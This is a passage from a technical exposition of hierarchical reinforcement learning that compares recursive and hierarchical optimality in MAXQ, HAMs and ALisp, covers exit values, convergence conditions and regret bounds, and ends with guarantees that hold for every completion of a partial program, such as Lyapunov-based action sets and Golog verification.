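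The programmer can also remove the problem by changing the program. If `leave-by-near-door` and `leave-by-far-door` are separate subtasks, each has only one exit, and the main program chooses between them, taking into account the walk to the goal. Dietterich thinks earlier researchers had not noticed the weakness of recursive optimality because their subtasks all ended in a single state. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which uses MAXQ for vehicle control, describes another remedy. The designer can make the relevant facts, in this case the location of the goal, parameters of the subtask. The learner then treats leaving the room as a different subtask for each goal.

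MAXQ has this burden, but its subtasks don't depend on their context. Suppose the room has 25 cells, the robot has four moves, and the goal can be in any of 50 places outside. A recursively optimal `leave-room` needs 25 × 4 = 100 Q-values, whatever the goal is, and other programs can reuse it. A hierarchically optimal one may choose a different door for each goal, so a plain table needs 100 × 50 = 5,000 Q-values.

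The savings in Dietterich's taxi problem are similar. Its 500 states combine 25 squares, five possible places for the passenger (one of them inside the taxi) and four destinations. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values for its six actions. MAXQ would need 14,000 if every subtask used the whole state, including 8,000 for navigation. The route to a given place doesn't depend on where the passenger is or wants to go, so navigation needs only 400 values without those two variables. The expected reward of a single move is always −1, so four values, one for each direction, replace another 2,000.

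In Parr and Russell's maze, MAXQ can ignore almost none of the state, and it used 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for ordinary Q-learning and, by Parr's count, about 4,300 for the HAM. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster than ordinary Q-learning. It did worse than a policy Dietterich wrote by hand, which used information about the context that a recursively optimal subtask ignores.

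The maze also shows how a subtask can go wrong when only its own ending counts. A subtask for getting through a hallway should end when the agent reaches an intersection, but the quickest way to do that is to step back into the intersection the agent has just left. Dietterich had to require a different intersection. The HAM needs no such rule because its learner takes the goal into account, and stepping back brings the agent no closer to it. In a two-room version of the door problem, one subtask is to leave the left room. The other, in the right room, ends at the goal or at either door, whichever is nearest. Under this natural but careless definition, the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever from most starting points.

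Hierarchical optimality doesn't always serve the designer's intentions, though. Andre and Russell's patrol robot loitered in the mail room because its route choices took account of the mail it might collect later. A navigation routine judged only by how quickly it arrives would have had no reason to loiter. Recursive optimality can therefore make a subroutine more predictable by holding it to the purpose the designer wrote down, provided that purpose is the right one. Under hierarchical optimality, a reward anywhere in the program can change what a subroutine does, so predicting how the robot crosses a room requires knowing what it will do afterward.

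### What a learner can safely ignore

Dietterich concluded that, in general, a learner could achieve hierarchical optimality only by representing each subtask's values using the entire state. Andre and Russell showed in 2002 that this was too pessimistic, because a learner can often ignore much of the state and still find the best completion that the program allows.

*State abstraction* means ignoring variables that don't matter to the decision at hand. It is *safe* if the agent's best choice stays the same. "Safe" here refers only to reward and has nothing to do with accidents. A variable can have a large effect on the total reward and still be safe to ignore, as long as it affects all the options equally. Marthi and colleagues state this as a short lemma. If

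$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_1(\omega,u) + Q_2(\omega),$$

then the option $u$ with the highest $Q$ is also the one with the highest $Q_1$, because $Q_2$ adds the same amount to each. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares may end the day richer or poorer depending on the stock market, but doesn't have to follow the market to decide where to turn.

The taxi's choice of direction on the way to Ann works the same way. Suppose she is three blocks away, her destination is five blocks further on, her fare is 20 points and each action loses the taxi 1 point. The taxi can expect another 30 points from later passengers. Once it reaches Ann, the pickup subtracts 1, the delivery adds 20 − 6 = 14 and the later passengers add 30, so the exit value of the navigation subroutine is 43.

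| Next move | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_e$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block closer | −1 | −2 | 43 | 40 |
| One block further away | −1 | −4 | 43 | 38 |

Moving closer is better by 2 points, and would still be if the exit value were 430, because the navigation can only end with the taxi at Ann's location and everything else unchanged. When a choice can't affect the state in which a subroutine ends, the learner can leave out $Q_e$ and every variable that affects only $Q_e$. The recursively optimal and hierarchically optimal moves are then the same.

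The choice of passenger, by contrast, determines where the taxi will be after the drop-off. An ALisp learner can ignore the rest of the world while driving and still consider the future when it chooses a passenger. Andre and Russell tested their method on two variants of Dietterich's taxi problem. Combining state abstraction with hierarchical optimality led to faster learning and better policies, and the agent could transfer skills from one problem to another.

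Two options rarely have exactly the same exit value outside such tidy examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much an agent can lose by treating states as identical when they are only similar. Their result concerns MDPs in general, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the optimal Q-values of any two merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, the loss is at most

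$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at most 2 points out of a possible 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100. The actual loss may be far smaller, but small errors can add up when distant rewards count heavily.

Dietterich points out that discounting causes a second difficulty. The taxi always finishes picking Ann up at the same place, wherever it started. Without discounting, the rewards after the pickup are therefore worth the same, and the learner can store one number for them. Discounting makes that value depend on the length of the drive, so the learner has to store a separate number for each starting place.

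### Computing exit values from the calling subroutine

The taxi's navigation has only one possible ending because the example is so simplified. If the taxi uses fuel, its route determines how much is left on arrival, so the exit value matters again. Marthi and colleagues found a way to account for the exit value without learning it separately for every subroutine.

They start from the fact that when a subroutine ends, the subroutine that called it continues, and the learner already has values for that one. Let $P_e(\omega' \mid \omega,u)$ be the *exit distribution*, the probability that the current subroutine will end in joint state $\omega'$ if the agent now chooses $u$. Then

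$$Q_e(\omega,u) = \sum_{\omega'} P_e(\omega' \mid \omega,u)\, V(\omega').$$

The value $V(\omega')$ again has three parts: the reward during the caller's next activity, the reward from then until the caller ends, and the caller's own exit value. The exit value depends in turn on the subroutine one level further up, and so on up the stack to the main program, whose exit value is zero because nothing follows it. Marthi and colleagues prove that $Q_r$, $Q_c$ and the exit distributions are together enough to act optimally, assuming the program is certain to end.

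In the taxi example, this calculation gave 43 points by adding −1 from the rest of `fetch`, 14 from the rest of `serve` and 30 from the rest of the main loop.

To avoid repeating the whole calculation at every choice, a subroutine that calls another passes down a function that gives the value of each possible ending. The called subroutine combines this function with its own exit distribution and adds the result to $Q_r$ and $Q_c$. The agent then picks the option with the highest total. If the called subroutine calls another, it passes down a new function computed from these totals.

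Suppose `leave-room` makes a single choice between the doors and then walks to the chosen one. It has to learn where each walk ends and how many points the robot loses on the way, which is 3 for the near door and 4 for the far one. The main program passes it the values of leaving by each door, −10 for the near one and −2 for the far one. If the goal moves, the main program passes different values, and the robot can change doors without learning anything new about the room. This also works when the robot doesn't always leave by the door it chose. If a crowd pushes it out through the near door on one in ten of its walks to the far one, and the walk still takes 4 steps, the exit value of choosing the far door is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.8.

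The learning algorithm that Andre and Russell had developed, HORDQ, estimates $Q_r$, $Q_c$ and $Q_e$ directly. The new one, Hierarchically Optimal Cascaded Q-learning (HOCQ), estimates the exit distribution instead of $Q_e$. When a choice leads straight to an exit, HOCQ shifts some probability to that exit. If it had given the far door a probability of 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, leaving by the far door raises this to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64. When another choice in the same subroutine comes first, HOCQ moves its estimate towards the exit probabilities it has stored for that later choice. (The printed formula also multiplies these by the probability of reaching the later choice. This appears to be a mistake, since the agent's experience already reflects that probability.)

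Marthi and colleagues compared HOCQ and HORDQ with RORDQ, a recursively optimal counterpart of HORDQ, on a 6-by-6 taxi grid with two passengers and 15,552 states. In results averaged over 10 runs, HOCQ learned slightly faster than HORDQ. This surprised them, because neither algorithm used state abstraction for the part in which they differ. RORDQ settled on a slightly worse policy than the other two, one that took generous passengers to remote places too readily.

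For example, suppose the taxi loses one point per step and must choose between two passengers. The first earns it 20 points for a 10-step trip that ends in a far corner, from which it can expect another 30. The second earns it 14 points for a 6-step trip that ends in the center, from which it can expect another 36. Within `serve`, the first passenger is worth 10 points and the second 8, so a recursively optimal taxi takes the first. With the exit values included, the totals are 40 and 44, so the second is the better choice.

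The loss in the experiment was small because the grid was small and no corner was very far from the next passenger. Dietterich warns that recursively optimal policies can be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones, and the definition sets no limit on the difference. Moving the goal 100 steps away from the near door would make the recursively optimal robot walk 103 steps instead of 6.

### When more of the world matters

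HOCQ still has to predict the complete state in which a subroutine will end, including things the agent can't influence. Marthi and colleagues therefore added traffic to the taxi problem. Traffic has ten levels and changes at random after each trip, and above a certain level the taxi pays a toll for every passenger. The tolls affect the taxi's income but are the same whichever passenger it takes. HOCQ had trouble learning to choose passengers reliably when it had to predict traffic. When the designers specified that it could leave traffic out, it learned as quickly as in the version without traffic.

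Traffic is harder to leave out if it changes at every time step. A long trip then ends in different traffic from a short one, and in the experiment traffic tended to get worse. But the choice of passenger affects the traffic at the end of a trip only by affecting when the trip ends. So `serve` needs to predict only the time and place of the drop-off, and its caller can supply the value of each combination, with the expected traffic already included. This separation again made learning much faster. The agent can also use all its trips together to learn how traffic develops over the day.

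In another variant, some squares are cliffs, and driving onto one brings a large penalty and ends the episode. The taxi's moves sometimes fail, so picking up a passenger in the mountains risks a fall. A fall would lose all future reward, so the agent needs the full exit value to decide whether a generous passenger there is worth the risk. Its prediction can still be simple, because for `serve` it only has to predict whether the taxi will fall and where it will end up.

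The method has difficulty when cliffs and changing traffic occur together. Suppose the taxi is approaching a fork where one road is slow and safe and the other is fast but runs along cliffs. The fast road is worth the risk only if traffic is getting bad enough for a toll. Traffic doesn't slow the taxi down, but the current traffic helps predict which road the taxi will choose and therefore when it will arrive. Marthi and colleagues see no way to handle such cases exactly and keep the exit distribution compact. Ignoring the traffic would make the agent systematically underestimate the exit value, because it would assume that its later decisions ignore traffic too.

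In all these experiments, people told the algorithm which variables it could ignore in each subroutine. HOCQ doesn't check these instructions. If a designer wrongly declares that the choice of passenger has no effect on the risk of falling, the learner leaves that risk out of the exit value, and the taxi may accept the generous passenger in the mountains. This could happen with the same program and the same reward function, including its large penalty for driving off a cliff.

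## When learning finds the best completion

An agent with unlimited time can find the best completion of its program by trial and error. Parr and Russell prove that in any environment with finitely many states, HAMQ-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal option at every choice point of the reduced process. Andre and Russell extend the theorem to programmable machines. Both results depend on conditions that a real agent can easily violate.

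### Why the Q-values converge

The proof reduces HAMQ-learning to ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the agent takes option $u$ at choice $x$, collects discounted reward $r_c$ and accumulated discount $\gamma_c$, and arrives at the next choice $x'$. It has no decisions to make on the way, so the program and the environment alone determine how likely each course of events is. On average, the target for the update is

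$$(TQ)(x,u) = E\big[\, r_c + \gamma_c \max_{u'} Q(x',u') \mid x,u \,\big].$$

An agent acting directly in the reduced process would receive the same average target. The update therefore amounts to

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \alpha\big[\,(TQ)(x,u) - Q(x,u) + w\,\big],$$

where $w$ is the random difference between one run and the average.

The operation $T$ shrinks errors. For example, if an option takes two steps half the time and four steps otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9, the expected discount is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.656 ≈ 0.73. If the values at the next choice are wrong by up to 10 points, the average target is therefore wrong by at most 7.3. The random differences average zero, so they cancel out over many visits. Given these two facts, a general theorem on *stochastic approximation*, the solving of equations from noisy measurements, implies that the table converges to the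 only solution of $Q = TQ$, which is the table of Q-values for the best completion.

### What goes wrong without each condition

The table has to be finite, and with programmable machines it is, because their memory is finite. An ALisp program can violate this condition, for example by keeping a list of every street the taxi has driven down. Each step then produces a new joint state, so no entry is updated twice. Unlimited recursion has the same effect, since every depth of the stack is a different joint state.

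The agent also has to keep trying every option. For the robot in the previous section, leaving by the near door is worth −13 and leaving by the far door is worth −6. Suppose its table starts at −15 for the near door and −20 for the far one. If the robot always picks the higher entry, it leaves by the near door, that entry rises to −13, and it never discovers that the far door is better. One remedy is to explore with probability $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a choice point. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent never stops exploring, though it explores less and less often. With $1/n^2$, it would explore only about 1.6 times on average at each choice point. The agent must also keep returning to every choice point, so a robot that can fall down a staircase and can't climb back up needs somebody to carry it.

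The learning rate must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Formally, the rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ for each entry must satisfy

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty .$$

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both requirements. The sequence 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … shrinks too fast. Even with perfectly accurate targets, half of the initial error would remain forever, because the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … equals 1/2. A constant rate of 0.1 removes the initial error, but random variation in the targets keeps changing the entry. If individual targets vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the entry's standard deviation stays at about 2.3 points. An agent whose two best options differ by 1 point would then keep switching between them.

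Each entry has to stand for one joint state and option. Parr and Russell warn that grouping different states together can make reinforcement learning oscillate or diverge. Suppose a learner stores a single number $w$ and estimates the value of one choice as $w$ and the value of the next as $2w$. All rewards are 0, so both correct values are 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, an update at the first choice moves $w$ a tenth of the way towards $1.8w$, which multiplies it by 1.08. Updates at the second choice shrink $w$. But if the learner works from stored experience and updates the first choice much more often, $w$ grows without limit. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which also use the same numbers for many situations, or the robot soccer keepers, which estimated Q-values from distances and angles.

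The agent must know the true state whenever it makes a choice. For example, two hallways might look identical to a robot. Turning left earns 10 points in one and loses 10 in the other, while turning right earns 1 point in both. If the robot is in each hallway equally often, its learned value for "left" approaches 0 and its learned value for "right" approaches 1. It settles on turning right, although a robot that knew which hallway it was in could average 5.5. A memory variable that records which hallway the robot entered would solve this. Parr and Russell point out that HAMs work without modification in partly hidden environments if the agent reaches choice points only where the state is unambiguous. A designer can use fixed code to bring the robot to a recognizable place before it has to choose.

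Finally, the discount has to shrink future values between choices, or the program has to be certain to end. The following fragment violates both requirements:

```
choose:                                   <- open
    reconsider: return to this choice
    act: carry out the task
```

Reconsidering takes no time and earns nothing, so its discount is 1 and its value is that of the best option at the same choice. If acting is worth 5 points, the equation is

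$$Q(\text{reconsider}) = \max\big(Q(\text{reconsider}),\, 5\big),$$

and every number from 5 upwards solves it. An entry that starts at 20 stays at 20, and the agent prefers reconsidering to acting forever. If the task instead costs 5 points, an entry that starts at 0 also never changes. In that case the learner hasn't even made a mistake, because standing still is the cheapest behavior the program allows.

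Parr and Russell state their theorem for any HAM, but it fails for this one. Parr's assumption that a HAM never runs forever without acting rules out such programs. A designer can enforce this assumption by checking the machines for loops made only of choices and calls. Loops that contain real actions are harmless with discounting. Without discounting, they cause the same problem if they incur no penalty. For example, a taxi that incurred no penalty for driving in circles might never deliver anyone.

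### The weaker guarantee for MAXQ

MAXQ-Q, the learning algorithm for MAXQ, also converges with probability 1, but to a recursively optimal policy. The robot with the two doors would learn to reach its goal in 6 steps with HAMQ-learning and in 13 with MAXQ-Q, and further training would not remove the difference.

The proof for MAXQ-Q is more involved because each subtask learns its own behavior. While `leave-room` is still learning, a call to it may end at one door now and at another later, so the environment keeps changing for the subtask that calls it. The proof therefore works up from the bottom of the hierarchy. Single actions have fixed effects, so the subtasks that call only single actions converge. Calling these subtasks then has stable effects, which lets the next level converge, and so on up to the main task.

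This requires every subtask to explore less and less and to break ties in a fixed order. Otherwise, a subtask could keep alternating between two equally near exits, and its caller would never have a stable environment. HAMQ-learning needs no rule for ties, since choices with equal Q-values are equally good for the whole program. Its Q-values converge even if the agent never reduces its exploration, but the agent's behavior then stays worse than the best completion.

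### Regret and the price of a restriction

Under similar conditions, ordinary Q-learning converges to the globally optimal policy, which is at least as good as any completion. A partial program therefore can't improve on the policy that Q-learning eventually reaches, but it can speed up learning. In Parr and Russell's maze, Q-learning was still behind learning with a partial program after 20 million steps. Convergence theorems don't cover how much reward the agent loses before it has learned, which is what matters in practice.

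*Regret* measures this loss. It is the difference between what the best policy would have earned on average over the same time and what the learner actually earned. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analyze the regret of an agent that chooses among a fixed set of options instead of single actions. After $n$ decisions that took $T_n$ time steps in total,

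$$\text{regret} = \text{regret within the restricted problem} + T_n\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_O),$$

where $\rho^*$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn and $\rho^*_O$ is the highest that the options allow. The equation only splits up a total, so it also holds for partial programs, with the best completion in place of $\rho^*_O$.

The first term can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of decisions, but the second grows in proportion to time. Suppose that after $T$ steps, an agent without a program has lost $1000\sqrt{T}$ points while learning and an agent with a program has lost only $100\sqrt{T}$, but the program's restrictions lose the second agent another 0.1 points per step. The agent with the program is ahead for the first 81 million steps and behind after that. If reward is the only concern, a restriction that makes sense for a robot with a short working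 life may not make sense for one that runs indefinitely.

The algorithm that Fruit and Lazaric study is optimistic. It keeps a range of plausible values for every reward, duration and transition probability, and follows the policy that would be best if the most favorable values were true. With $S$ states, $O$ options that last at most $T_{\max}$ steps, and rewards of at most 1 per step, its regret within the restricted problem is at most of the order

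$$D\,S\sqrt{O\,n} + T_{\max}\sqrt{S\,O\,n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The *diameter* $D$ is the expected time the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, traveling as quickly as it can. Fruit and Lazaric also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

Restrictions can slow learning by making the diameter larger. In one of their examples, the agent moves on a square grid with, say, 100 cells on each side, and each option moves it up to $m$ steps in one direction but may stop after any step. By their formula for large grids, the bound on regret with options is about 0.83 times the bound without them when $m$ is 3 or 4, but slightly larger than the bound without them when $m$ is 8. In their simulations, moderately long options also helped and very long ones hurt.

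They then consider options that always move exactly $m$ steps. The agent can still reach the target as quickly as before, so the best behavior remains available. But it may be unable to move directly to a neighboring cell, and the diameter grows by a factor of $1 + m^2$, so no value of $m$ meets their condition for faster learning. A designer of a partial program could make the same mistake by allowing the best behavior while making it hard for the agent to reach the situations it has to learn about.

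The bound covers SMDPs in general, so it applies to the decision process that a partial program induces, under some conditions. Every decision must take some time, which rules out choosing a speed and then immediately choosing a direction, though a designer can merge the two into one choice with eight options. The agent must also be able to get from any choice point to any other. The bound is for the optimistic algorithm and average reward, so it gives no rate for HAMQ-learning.

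If an option can pass through the same state twice, as it can when moves sometimes fail, its duration has no upper limit. The bound then gets an extra factor that grows slowly with time, so the bound eventually exceeds the one for learning without options. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a weakness of options or only of the proof.

A good hierarchy can also bring much larger gains. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks on which learners without the hierarchy have regret at least on the order of $2^{W/2}\sqrt{H^2N}$, where $H$ is the task's length and $W$ is the length of a stretch that the hierarchy lets a learner skip when planning. For a stretch of 20 steps, the first factor is 1,024. The paper also describes tasks that appear to fit a hierarchy but on which using it can reduce reward by an amount proportional to $H$. These tasks were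 built to show extremes, so they don't indicate what a typical program would gain or lose.

### Repeated parts and approximate models

Wen, Precup and colleagues, in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), show how much more efficiently an agent can learn when parts of its environment repeat. Their example is a robot that collects garbage in a building with many similar rooms. The robot knows in advance how the building divides into parts and which parts are alike, so what it learns in one room applies to every room of the same type. If each part has at most $M$ states, including the states just outside its exits, and there are $K$ types of part, the regret bound contains $M\sqrt{K}$ where an earlier bound contained the total number of states.

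Suppose there are 100 rooms of 25 cells each, and the rooms come in four types with up to five exit states per room. The earlier bound then contains a factor of 2,500 and the new one a factor of 30 × 2 = 60, which is about 42 times smaller. Average regret per run falls with the square root of the number of runs, so reaching a given guarantee takes about 1,700 times fewer runs. This reduction comes from knowledge about the environment, and the agent can still take any action. A partial program that uses one `cross-room` routine everywhere contains similar knowledge, but the theorem doesn't cover it. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) points out that the algorithm behind the new bound doesn't learn a hierarchical policy, and then gives a sample bound for learning one.

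Knowing which rooms are alike also speeds up planning. Wen and colleagues solve each type of room for several *exit profiles*, which are guesses at what its exits are worth, and then plan a route among the exits. This replaces the exact exit values of an ALisp learner with a short list of candidates. If no candidate is close to the true values, the resulting policy loses some reward in every run.

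*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) drops the requirement that exit profiles be known, since in practice they rarely are. The designer supplies a small model in which whole regions, such as rooms, are single states. The model is *realizable* if the agent can imitate each of its moves in the real environment, reaching the next region with nearly the same probability, speed and reward. The imitation has to work from every entrance, so the model may take into account which region the agent came from.

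The RARL algorithm learns these imitations one at a time. In each region it maximizes reward while keeping the probability of reaching each neighboring region above the level specified in the model. With high probability, RARL behaves nearly optimally in all but a limited number of runs. That number is polynomial in the size of the small model, the desired accuracy and the number of samples needed to learn a single imitation.

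The theorem assumes that the model never underestimates what the agent can achieve, that its transition probabilities are nearly right, and that imitations learned early still work after later ones change where the agent enters a region. RARL can correct rewards that are too high. It is less forgiving about probabilities. If the agent falls short by up to $\beta$ on the model's discounted measure of how often it reaches a region, the guaranteed loss is at most

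$$\frac{\beta\,\bar S}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

plus terms for errors in rewards and learning. Here $\bar S$ is the number of regions and $\bar\gamma$ is the model's own discount factor. With 10 regions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\bar\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this comes to 40 points. No policy can earn more than 20, so the guarantee is empty unless the model is even more accurate.

RARL's guarantee also concerns a different goal. It compares the agent with the best policy of any kind, and the small model forbids nothing. For actual partial programs, Bauer and colleagues' Haskell work bounds the number of mistakes, but only for recursive functions with a single open choice per call.

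### Learning in Golog programs

The Berkeley learners don't need outcome probabilities, while DTGolog has a logical description of what actions do. *Reinforcement Learning for Golog Programs with First-Order State-Abstraction* (Beck and Lakemeyer, 2012) combines these advantages in a language called QGolog. The designer writes a Golog program and axioms for the actions but doesn't specify how likely each outcome is. The agent runs the program repeatedly and updates Q-values at the program's choice points, as in HAMQ-learning.

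The axioms let QGolog identify the relevant facts automatically. In one experiment, the agent picks a block and moves it onto another. It earns 5 points if a green block is then on a red one, and loses 1 point otherwise. Moves of light blocks fail 10% of the time, and moves of heavy blocks fail 90% of the time. QGolog reasons backwards from the reward through the program to derive descriptions such as "there is a light green block and a red block, both with nothing on top". It stores Q-values for these descriptions instead of for arrangements of particular blocks. It needed 504 descriptions, regardless of the number of blocks.

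Each run used a new random arrangement of 5 to 50 blocks, so an agent using an ordinary table would hardly ever have encountered the same state twice. In results averaged over ten trials, the agent began making good choices after about ten runs. Beck and Lakemeyer kept the learning rate and the probability of exploring at 0.1 throughout, so the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee the early success they observed.

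In ALisp, people specify which variables the learner can ignore, and they can make mistakes. QGolog avoids these mistakes as long as the axioms and the reward function are right, but it requires more computation. In a second experiment, the agent had to get a box to a particular city by truck, which required 1,904 descriptions. When Beck and Lakemeyer also let the agent choose the destination, they could no longer compute the descriptions, because their number can grow exponentially as more choices of objects are nested inside one another.

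QGolog also restricts the learned part of a program to a finite number of steps, so that part can't contain recursion or open-ended loops such as the endless "reconsider" loop. The designer can still put the learned part inside an ordinary loop, for example to have the agent learn which block to remove and repeat this until the table is empty.

Tests constrain behavior less strictly in QGolog than in DTGolog, however. A DTGolog interpreter looks ahead and can reject a choice that is sure to fail a later test. A QGolog agent carries out its choice, and if a test then fails, it receives a penalty and the run ends. The penalty must be large enough that every successful run earns more than any failed one. In the example of the two medicine cabinets, worth 12 and 10 points, a penalty of 3 is enough, since a failed run then earns at most 9. But if the first cabinet's lock works only half the time,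 choosing that cabinet is worth 12 − 0.5 × 3 = 10.5 points on average, which is still more than 10, so a perfectly trained agent would choose it and leave it unlocked half the time.

The program can read the Q-values while it runs. Beck and Lakemeyer suggest that in a high-risk situation an agent could compare the learned behavior with a hand-written routine designed for safety, and choose the routine even if it yields less reward. Early in training, though, the Q-values may be very inaccurate, so a program that relied on them to detect danger could switch to the safe routine too late.

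## What can be guaranteed for every completion

A *property of every completion* is a statement about an agent's behavior that is true however the agent makes the choices its program leaves open. For example, the ALisp taxi never attempts a drop-off with nobody on board, even at the start of training or if its Q-values diverge.

The argument that such a property makes an agent safer has three premises:

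1. The agent does only what its program allows.
2. In a model of the environment, everything the program allows has the stated property.
3. The model matches the real environment in every respect that matters to the property.

If all three are true, the property holds in the real environment, both during exploration and after training. It holds even if the learner is badly tuned, half trained or completely random, and the conditions for convergence don't have to be met. The reward function can also be wrong, although it still affects which allowed behavior the agent ends up with. The guarantee covers only the stated property, so a robot that is guaranteed not to fall down the stairs may still block the fire exit.

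### Treating the learner as an opponent

Nobody knows in advance what a learner will choose, so a check of the program has to cover every choice the learner could make. It can do this by examining each option in each joint state once, rather than examining each completion. With 30 joint states that each offer two options, there are about a billion completions but only 60 options. The check starts from the initial joint state, follows every option to every outcome that has a nonzero probability, and stops when it finds no new joint states. If it hasn't found a forbidden state by then, no completion can reach one.

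As an example, take a delivery robot in a hallway two cells wide, with walls on all sides and an open stairwell (S) in the lower row:

```
            1       2       3       4       5
upper       .       .       .       .      goal
lower     start     .       S       .       .
```

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and it must never enter the stairwell, S. If every move works for certain, only three moves lead into S: right from lower 2, left from lower 4 and down from upper 3. A program that offers every move except these three keeps the robot out of S however it chooses among them, even at random. The robot starts outside S, and every move on offer takes it to another cell outside S.

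Now let each move work with probability 0.8 and slip to either side with probability 0.1 each. A robot that runs into a wall stays where it is. Moving right from upper 3 now ends in the stairwell one time in ten, because the robot may slip down. Moving up from lower 2 is just as risky, because it may slip right. To keep the word "never", the designer has to leave out every move that could possibly end in the stairwell:

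| Cell | Offered if moves are certain | Offered if moves can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Upper 3 | up, left, right | up |
| Lower 2 | up, down, left | left |
| Lower 4 | up, down, right | right |

In upper 3, the robot can now only push against the wall, and it gets past the stairwell only by slipping to the right. This takes about 12 steps on average, even with the best choices elsewhere, compared with little more than one if it could move straight on. A third row would help a lot, because the robot could then pass along the far wall, where a single slip can't take it into the stairwell.

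The designer might instead accept a small probability of falling. The check then has to find the highest probability that any completion can produce. This is 1 in the stairwell, and in every other joint state it is the smallest solution of

$$p(\omega) = \max_{u} \sum_{\omega'} P(\omega' \mid \omega, u)\, p(\omega').$$

Suppose the program offers only "right" in upper 3. On each attempt, the robot gets across with probability 0.8, falls with probability 0.1, and otherwise hits the wall and tries again, so each crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.1/0.9 ≈ 11%. But the program doesn't limit the number of crossings. A completion could keep sending the robot back into upper 3 from the right, and the robot would eventually fall with probability 1. To guarantee at most 11%, the program needs a memory variable that records the first crossing, and after that it must not offer any move that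 could take the robot back. If it allowed ten crossings, the probability of a fall could reach 69%.

### Action sets that guarantee arrival

A robot that pushes against a wall forever never falls, so a designer may also want to guarantee that the agent gets somewhere. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by offering only actions that bring the agent closer to its target. They measure closeness with a *Lyapunov function* $L$, which assigns a number to every state and is positive everywhere outside the target. If every allowed action either reaches the target or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$, then an agent that starts in state $s$ arrives within

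$$\lceil L(s)/\Delta \rceil$$

steps, whatever it chooses. With $L(s) = 7$ and $\Delta = 2$, that is four steps, because a fifth state outside the target would need a negative $L$. On the way, the agent also never enters a state with a higher $L$ than the one it started in, which can serve as a safety limit.

If actions can fail, it is enough that $L$ has an upper limit and that each action lowers it by $\Delta$ with at least some fixed positive probability. Suppose the limit is $3\Delta$ and the minimum probability is 0.8. Three successes in a row then always reach the target, and any three consecutive steps all succeed with probability at least 0.8³ = 0.512. The probability that the agent hasn't arrived after 30 steps is therefore at most 0.488¹⁰, which is less than 0.1%.

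Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to gain energy, and $L$ is the energy it still lacks. Every second, the agent picks a controller. Two of the controllers always add energy, while others simply push in one direction. In the first three designs below, the motor also switches off once the pendulum has enough energy to reach the top by itself. The results come from 25 runs, in test trials without exploration:

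| Controllers on offer | Success in first ten trials | Time to goal after training | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that add energy | 100% | 21.0 s | 35 s |
| Those, plus constant pushes | 96% | 19.8 s | over 900 s |
| Constant pushes | 82% | 19.5 s | over 900 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller | 50% | 18.7 s | over 900 s |

The second agent had both safe controllers but still sometimes failed, because it did not have to use them. It was more reliable while exploring, when a tenth of its choices were random and it was therefore bound to add energy often enough to reach the goal eventually. Its longest training trial took 81 seconds.

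The guarantee also made the best achievable behavior slower. The first agent could never brake the pendulum, although braking turns it around faster and helps later in the swing. The same trade-off appeared with a simulated three-jointed arm. After training, the average cost was 320 for the restricted agent and 284 for the unrestricted one, but the highest cost in a single test trial was 2,412 for the restricted agent and 244,510 for the unrestricted one.

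Perkins and Barto knew the exact physics of these systems, and they acknowledge that in such cases an agent could learn in simulation, where accidents are harmless. Their guarantee is therefore most useful when the designer knows the part of the environment that matters for safety but not the rest. For example, a designer can know exactly where a building's stairs are without knowing when Ray is in his office. Chow, Nachum and colleagues later applied Lyapunov functions to agents that must obey separate safety constraints while maximizing reward, again aiming to keep them safe during training as well as afterward (*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

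### Verifying Golog programs

The search through the joint states always ends for a HAM in a finite environment. It is not guaranteed to end for an ALisp program with unlimited recursion or for a Golog program, which can describe an unlimited number of objects. *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs* (Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2014) identifies restrictions under which an algorithm can always determine whether a Golog program has a given property, and shows that dropping any one of them makes the problem undecidable.

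*Decidable Verification of Decision-Theoretic GOLOG* (Claßen and Zarrieß, 2017) extended this line of work to DTGolog. A property is valid there only if it holds for every policy the program allows and in every initial situation the designer's description leaves possible. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box with a vase in it from one shelf to another. A move works 90% of the time. Otherwise the robot drops the box, and the vase breaks unless the box contains bubble wrap. The program repeats the move until the unbroken vase is on the second shelf, and the property is that the program succeeds with probability at least 95%.

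| Moves allowed | Success with bubble wrap | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

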